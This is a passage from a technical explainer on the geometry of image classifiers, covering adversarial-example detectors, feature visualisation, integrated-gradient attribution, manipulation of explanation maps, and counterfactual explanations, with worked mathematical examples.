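| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | CIFAR-10 | Length 4 | At least 56% | 10% |
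| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | At least 66% | 79% |

Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector against informed attackers, but the check still casts doubt on the result. On MNIST, a change of length 8.9 is longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often replace the digit with a different one, which no detector can recognise as an alteration. Tramèr concludes that the attack in the test was probably far weaker than the worst case.

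A detector that fails the check could still work, because its developers may have made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing. Tramèr argues that they should then claim the breakthrough openly and expect scrutiny. Passing the check doesn't prove a claim either. Roth and colleagues' claim isn't implausible, since it is below the best classifier's 79%, but it could still be false.

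The path-based detector also passes. Half of its test images were adversarial, so its 91.8% accuracy on PGD means its false-alarm and miss rates add up to 16.4%. VGG-16 misclassified about 17% of the unaltered images, which lowers the bound to about 67%, nearly the same as for Roth and colleagues. With FGSM, the bound drops to 23%. GradID's 98.4% detection rate on BIM does not show a breakthrough unless false alarms are also counted. False alarms on a fifth of unaltered images would lower the bound to 78%, even before subtracting the classifier's own errors.

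Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes up to 4/255, and a detector had a proven 37% for changes up to 8/255. Tramèr cautions that the comparison means less here, because extra computation can clearly help prove a classifier robust.

The theorem also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. It doesn't directly cover adversarial patches, which can change one block of an image by any amount, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey that inequality.

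### What a detector can still do

An imperfect detector can still be useful. Any altered image that gets past both the classifier and the detector would also have fooled the classifier alone, so adding a detector never makes it easier for an attacker to get a wrong label accepted. It may force the attacker to use more computation, make larger changes or give up on some images. It can also catch people who run a standard attack without knowing about the detector, and high detection rates on fixed attacks are good evidence that it works for this purpose.

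Neither benefit conflicts with Tramèr's theorem, which concerns robustness against every change within a limit. But the defender has to show how much harder the attack becomes, and has to accept some false alarms on ordinary images. Rejection must also be a safe outcome. Tramèr's definition counts a rejected attack as a success for the defender, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt a system may be content to have inputs rejected.

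A credible evaluation would therefore report:

- the size limit on changes and how the researchers measure size
- the classifier's error rate on unaltered images, without removing its natural mistakes from the test
- the false-alarm and miss rates at a threshold chosen on separate images, since an AUC alone doesn't determine either rate
- the share of images on which at least one attack gets through, including attacks by informed attackers
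- the best known robust classifier's accuracy at half the size limit, for comparison
- the extra computation or larger changes that an informed attacker needs, if the claim is only that the detector raises the cost of an attack

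## Can geometry explain a model's decisions?

Geometry can show which inputs a classifier accepts as members of a class, including some that people can't recognize as anything. It is much weaker at explaining why the classifier gave a particular photograph its label. The best-known geometric method for that follows a path from a baseline image to the photograph and divides credit for the label among the pixels, but the division can change with the choice of path or baseline. The division also doesn't reliably predict how the classifier would respond if a pixel changed.

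### What a classifier accepts as a golf ball

Feature visualisation produces an image that strongly activates one part of a network. Researchers pick a unit, which is a single artificial neuron or a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image. They start from random noise and change the pixel values step by step to raise the unit's output. Each unit in the last layer computes the score for one class, so the result there is usually an image that the network confidently assigns to that class. The procedure is much like a targeted attack that starts from noise and has no limit on how much the pixels can change, but it usually adds penalties that make the result look more natural.

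Vrabel and colleagues made two such images for the class "golf ball" in GoogLeNet. Lowering the cross-entropy loss directly gave images that people find harder to recognise, for reasons the researchers don't know, so they maximised a different measure of the unit's response. By varying the penalties, they obtained one image that partly resembles a golf ball and another that contains only fine-grained patterns or noise, which they chose because it shows nothing recognisable. Both had practically zero loss for "golf ball". The straight line between them had a barrier, but the loss stayed several orders of magnitude below the usual threshold of 0.001 along a path with one bend.

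The whole path therefore appears to lie in the class-optimal set for "golf ball". It connects inputs without visible meaning to inputs that people can partly recognise. A feature visualisation is one point in the set, and the penalties determine which point the search finds. The image resembling a golf ball is not enough to show that GoogLeNet has learned what golf balls look like, because the noise meets the same criterion equally well.

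Vrabel and colleagues propose exploring the set systematically by finding more such images and connecting them. This would extend feature visualisation from separate images to continuous families. It might still miss many photographs whose labels people want to explain, because only extremely confident predictions qualify. For the heavily regularised vision transformers, a threshold of 0.001 would exclude every validation photograph.

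The set also doesn't show which features the model uses, because membership depends only on the loss. GoogLeNet might recognise real golf balls by their dimples or by the grass around them, and the noise might raise the same score through different units.

The untrained ResNet18 had a low-loss path even though the class names meant nothing to it, so a path alone is no evidence that a network has learned a concept. A measurement that differs between trained and untrained networks, such as loop filling, is more informative, but it may not track learning closely. Swaminathan and Akgün also tried loop filling on their CIFAR-100 networks after 1, 3, 10 and 30 epochs of training. They found no epoch at which loops became fillable, and the number of patches needed didn't rise or fall steadily.

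### How reliable is feature visualisation?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They showed that feature visualisation is unreliable in this sense by building a "fooling circuit" into GoogLeNet.

Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit that makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation shows a doughnut. The circuit includes a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation, with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit then passes on the output of the network's feather unit for photographs and of its doughnut unit for synthetic images. They could do this for every class at once, and GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1%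 to 68.7%.

They also found a method that doesn't need the extra classifier. Feature visualisation drives units to much higher outputs than photographs do. In a ResNet-50, they added filters that activate only at these high outputs, so photographs don't trigger them. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Both manipulations require access to the network, and few developers would have a reason to attempt them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore examined an unmodified GoogLeNet, comparing its internal responses to photographs of a class with its responses to the visualisation of that class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, which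 means the network's responses to a visualised cat were about as similar to its responses to photographs of cats as its responses to photographs of pizza were. The similarity rose in the last third.

This test covers one method on the last layer of one network, so other methods might do better. But it shows that a network can give an image the right label while processing it quite differently from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

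There is also a mathematical limit. A visualisation shows where a unit's output is highest, and the highest point of a function reveals little about the rest of it. Take two functions whose inputs lie between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both f and g have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell which input matters more, or whether the output at (1, 0) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

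Geirhos and colleagues proved that neural networks in general have the same problem. No method that uses only a network's extremes is guaranteed to predict its other outputs better than always guessing the midpoint. Mapping the whole class-optimal set would distinguish f from g, because the set's shape near (1, 1) depends on the weights. This doesn't work for every pair of networks, since two can have the same class-optimal set and behave differently everywhere else.

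### Cross-sections and projections

To draw decision regions on a page, one has to reduce thousands of dimensions to two. A cross-section does this by leaving out all inputs except those on one plane through an image x₀:

x(a, b) = x₀ + a·u + b·v

Here u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. Each point in the drawing is a single input that the model can label. The drawing also shows distances exactly, because an input at (a, b) is √(a² + b²) away from x₀ both on the page and in the input space.

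A linear projection plots every input x at the coordinates (u·x, v·x). Inputs that differ only in directions perpendicular to both u and v appear at the same point, even if the model gives them different labels. Paiton and colleagues list this as one of three problems with projections. The other two are that projections distort distances and that a plotted point can't be traced back to a single input. If two CIFAR-10 images differ in a random direction, the plotted distance between them is typically only √(2/3,072), or about 2.6%, of the true distance.

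A projection can make regions that are far apart in the input space seem to overlap. In a cross-section, parts of a region can look separate even though they join outside the cross-section, as the parts of the "dog" region do around the "cat" disc.

A cross-section also depends on which plane is chosen. In their drawings of a ResNet-50, Paiton and colleagues used one direction from their boundary search as the horizontal axis and chose the vertical axis so that the plane contained the farthest boundary point among their samples. The drawings therefore show how far away the boundary can be between the search directions, but not how far away it usually is.

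### Dividing the credit along a path

An attribution method explains a single prediction by giving each input value a share of the credit for the model's output. Assigning credit by the gradient can miss inputs that clearly matter, because the gradient measures only how the output reacts to small changes in each value. Suppose a model's output equals its single input x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output is 1 only because x has risen from 0.

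Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this problem by adding up gradients along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, typically a completely black one, and follows the straight line to the image x. The credit for pixel value i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the model's output for the class. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero on the second half. The credit is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. For image networks, a computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

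The credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. If the baseline's output is near zero, the method divides the whole output among the pixels. Unlike the paths in the connectivity experiments, which are meant to keep the prediction the same, this path runs from a neutral prediction to a confident one.

The same calculation works for any smooth path, but the choice of path can completely change the answer. For example, the function f = x₁x₂ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1), so there is one unit of credit to divide between x₁ and x₂. The gradient of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁.

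On the straight path, both inputs equal α throughout, so each gets

∫₀¹ α dα = ½

Now suppose the path changes x₁ first, going from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and then changes x₂, going to (1, 1). The gradient for x₁ is zero along the first segment because x₂ is still zero, so x₁ receives no attribution. x₂ receives the full attribution of 1 because x₁ is already 1 when x₂ changes.

Curved paths divide the credit in intermediate proportions. If x₁ = t and x₂ = t³, x₁ gets ¼ of the credit, because the integral of t³ from 0 to 1 is ¼, and x₂ gets the other ¾.

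| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ moves first | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ moves first | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ = x₁³ | ¼ | ¾ |

Each row adds up to 1. As *IG2* (2024) points out, completeness holds for a path of any shape, so it can't help to choose one. The function itself also gives no reason to prefer any row. Setting either input back to zero would reduce the output to zero, so both are necessary, and any division of credit between them is a convention.

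### Why the straight path?

The main argument for the straight path is symmetry. Two variables should get equal credit if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the baseline and the input. The variables in x₁x₂ meet this condition, so symmetry rules out the path on which x₁ moves first. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among single-path methods, only the one that uses the straight path preserves symmetry for every function.

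The result is weaker if a method may average over several paths. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that such averages can also preserve symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the straight path and an average over paths assign credit differently. The function is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it gets all the credit. The averaging method moves the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. Whichever input moves last raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

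A stronger symmetry rule doesn't settle the choice of path either. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) considers one that also covers inputs with unequal values, and gives a bent path that obeys it. The path runs from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (2, 1), with a mirrored version for the swapped inputs. For f = x₁x₂, the straight path between the same endpoints credits x₁ with ½ and x₂ with 1½, while the bent path credits them with 0 and 2.

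Several sets of rules single out the straight path, which strengthens the case for using it as a standard. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these results assumes a type of method and a path in advance. *IG2* instead builds its path from the model's own gradients. The symmetry rule is also limited for image classifiers. Swapping two pixels will usually change the output at least slightly, and when it does, the rule doesn't directly determine how those pixels should share the credit.

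### Baselines and unnatural images

The baseline matters as much as the path. For f = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) raises x₁'s credit from ½ to 1 and lowers x₂'s from ½ to 0. The new values are correct, but for a different comparison, because x₂ is now the same in the baseline and the input.

With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero credit because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If a classifier recognised a black cat by its silhouette, integrated gradients could give credit to the bright background around the cat but none to its fully black fur. With a white baseline, white pixels would get zero credit instead. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, but many images can meet that condition.

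The method also depends on how the model responds to images between the baseline and the photograph. The straight path from a black image consists of darkened copies of the photograph. If a network is already 95% confident at a fifth of the normal brightness and 96% confident at full brightness, then by completeness nearly all of the net credit comes from copies darker than any photograph in ordinary use. Paths that switch pixels on one at a time pass through partly black images. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such images could distort the attributions if they are very different from the training images.

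### The same output with a different explanation

Explanations can also change when the prediction doesn't. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that a network's output stayed nearly constant while its explanation map changed. An explanation map is a picture that shows how much credit each pixel gets. For each pair of photographs, they took the map of one as the target and altered the other until its map looked like the target. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

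‖h(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation map, g is the network's output, and γ determines how strongly the search penalises changes in the output.

One study tested six explanation methods, including integrated gradients, on 100 ImageNet images each, using the VGG-16 network. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, but their explanation maps closely resembled the target maps. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

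In the disc example, suppose the confidence in "cat" depends only on the distance from the centre. At (0.8, 0) the gradient points along x₁, so x₁ gets all the credit, while at (0, 0.8) x₂ gets all the credit even though the confidence is the same. An input can move between these points along a circle of radius 0.8 without changing the confidence. That quarter turn has length 1.26, but on a circle of radius 0.01 it would be only 0.016. A small change to the input can therefore change the gradient's direction a lot if the surface of constant output is tightly curved.

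Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with a smooth activation function:

change in the direction of the gradient ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface

The earlier measurements of nearly flat decision boundaries don't rule out such manipulation, because they concern a different surface and an attacker needs only a few tightly curved directions.

Dombrowski and colleagues defend against the manipulation by calculating the map on a smoothed copy of the network, in which each ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, is replaced with a gradual curve. With enough smoothing, the map returned to roughly what it was before the manipulation. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were possible but much less successful. The defence assumes that a map of the smoothed copy fairly explains the original network, but the two networks can respond differently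 to small changes.

Even after the manipulation, a gradient map correctly describes how the network reacts to tiny changes around the altered photograph. The experiment shows that this local reaction can differ completely between two images that look the same and get the same output. A doctor who takes such a map as the reason for a diagnosis would be relying on an explanation that an invisible change to the image could replace.

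### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions can be very unreliable for predicting what would happen if an input changed, although people often use them for this. For example, income can get positive credit for the approval of a loan even when a higher income would not raise the applicant's chances further.

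A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- Model A has the output x everywhere.
- Model B has the output 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness x gets a credit of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases model A's output and decreases model B's, so we can't tell from the credit which way the output will change.

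The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, both qualify.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range in question.
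- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any relevant behaviour near the current value with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Under these conditions, for any two ways a model might respond to an input, there are two models that respond in those ways, but the input has exactly the same attribution in both. So no test based only on the attribution is guaranteed to distinguish the two behaviours better than guessing.

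This result describes the worst case, and real training might produce only models for which attributions are informative, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising or lowering an input value would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that value. For most combinations of dataset and question, integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods did better on some of the tables of numerical data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

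The image experiments tested individual pixels, but people usually look at whole areas of an explanation map. The experiments therefore don't directly measure whether a bright patch over a dog's head identifies an important area. Grouping pixels doesn't restore the guarantee, because a version of the theorem also covers groups of inputs.

The result has exceptions, since most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. A more direct method is to change the input many times and run the model each time. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the question is whether changing one pixel by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives each random trial a 40% chance of revealing such an effect, so five trials find it 92% of the time. For ten pixels together, the chance per trial falls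 to roughly 0.4¹⁰, or one in 9,500, and finding the effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 trials. The number of trials needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved her loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. The usual aim is to find the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, so that the applicant learns what made the difference.

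One way to explain an image classifier's decision is to find a similar image that the model labels differently, which is the same search that produces adversarial examples. With ordinary training, the decision boundary is so close to most photographs that the smallest change that alters the label is invisible. A program that uses this search to explain why a photograph was labeled a cat and not a dog would return an image that looks the same as the original, and distance alone can't show whether that image is an explanation or an attack.

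What separates the two is whether people see a change of class as well:

| | The model's label stays the same | The model's label changes |
|---|---|---|
| People see the same class | Ordinary robustness | Adversarial example |
| People see another class | Invariance example | Counterfactual with a visible change |

An adversarial example is still a true counterfactual about the model, because the model would have given another label if the pixels had been slightly different. But it doesn't give a person a reason they can understand, because a single pixel value has no meaning of its own. The inputs in the loan example do, so even a small change to them can be informative.

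A visible change may not explain the model's decision either. If a program turns a cat on a sofa into a dog on a lawn, the model may have reacted to the animal, the background or both. Someone would have to change the animal and the background separately to find out.

The nearest counterfactual can also be unstable. In the disc example, the nearest "dog" to a cat at (0.01, 0) is just beyond (1, 0), while the nearest to a cat at (−0.01, 0) is just beyond (−1, 0), so two almost identical cats have counterfactuals in opposite directions. Similarly, Bilodeau and colleagues report that Fokkema and colleagues (2022) proved that attribution methods whose results vary smoothly with the input can fail to indicate the right change at points where the correct direction should switch.

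### Staying close to real images

One way to address several of these problems is to consider only realistic images. A generative model, which is trained to produce lifelike pictures, could supply the intermediate images on a path or the candidates for a counterfactual. This would exclude the darkened or partly black images on attribution paths, as well as counterfactuals that change a classification from cat to dog by adding invisible static.

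There is a mathematical reason to do this. Real images are thought to occupy a thin, curved surface within the input space. According to a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), one can extend a function from such a surface to the surrounding space and freely choose its slopes at right angles to the surface. Suppose that x₂ is zero in all real data, and that a model's output is

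f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c·x₂

The number c does not affect predictions on real data. But the gradient is (1, c), so with c = 100 a gradient map attributes nearly all of the prediction to x₂. A developer could choose c to hide the model's reliance on x₁. Restricting the gradient to directions in which real data vary prevents this, because the gradient becomes (1, 0) for every c.

The reply depends on knowing where real images lie in input space, which a generative model only approximates. The model may leave out rare but genuine images, and it may change several things at once because they appeared together in its training data. If it can't produce a dog on a sofa, then when it changes a cat on a sofa into a dog, it will also change the sofa into a lawn, whether or not the lawn affects the classifier's decision. The explanation then describes the generator as well as the classifier.

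Measuring how close an input is to real data also requires a choice of distance measure. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) studies a different setting from the image classifiers above and reports that explanations under one distance measure may not be interchangeable with those under another, even when the predictions are about equally good. It recommends that researchers report their choice of geometry along with the model. Realistic paths also leave out the inputs that an attacker would use, so they can't explain why a classifier fails on those inputs.

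### Counterexamples and controlled comparisons

Geometric evidence is strongest when it refutes a general claim, because one counterexample is enough and anyone with the model can check it. The noise that GoogLeNet confidently classifies as a golf ball refutes the claim that the network assigns high confidence to that label only when an image looks like a golf ball. Dombrowski and colleagues' altered photographs refute the claim that two images with the same appearance and output must have the same explanation. Neither refutation needs a path, but a path adds evidence that the counterexample belongs to a continuous family rather than being isolated.

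A comparison between models can support stronger conclusions if they differ in only one respect. Paiton and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture and found that adversarial training flattens decision boundaries. This finding is well supported because the networks differed only in their training, and the result was the same with other architectures, random seeds and a second dataset. But it doesn't show which features either network uses.

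Swaminathan and Akgün's comparison of six ImageNet classifiers is harder to interpret. The three newer networks needed about 4,500 to 6,800 patches per loop on average, and the three older ones about 15,600 to 24,200. But the networks also differed in how they scaled pixel values, and each was tested on images selected by its own predictions, so Swaminathan and Akgün don't attribute the difference to architecture.

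A controlled comparison could also test whether a geometric method detects the reason for a decision. Researchers could train one network on X-rays in which a watermark accompanies the disease, and another on the same X-rays without the watermark. They would then add and remove the watermark on new X-rays to confirm that only the first network relies on it. If a method's paths or maps looked the same for both networks, the method would have failed to detect the first network's reliance on the watermark.
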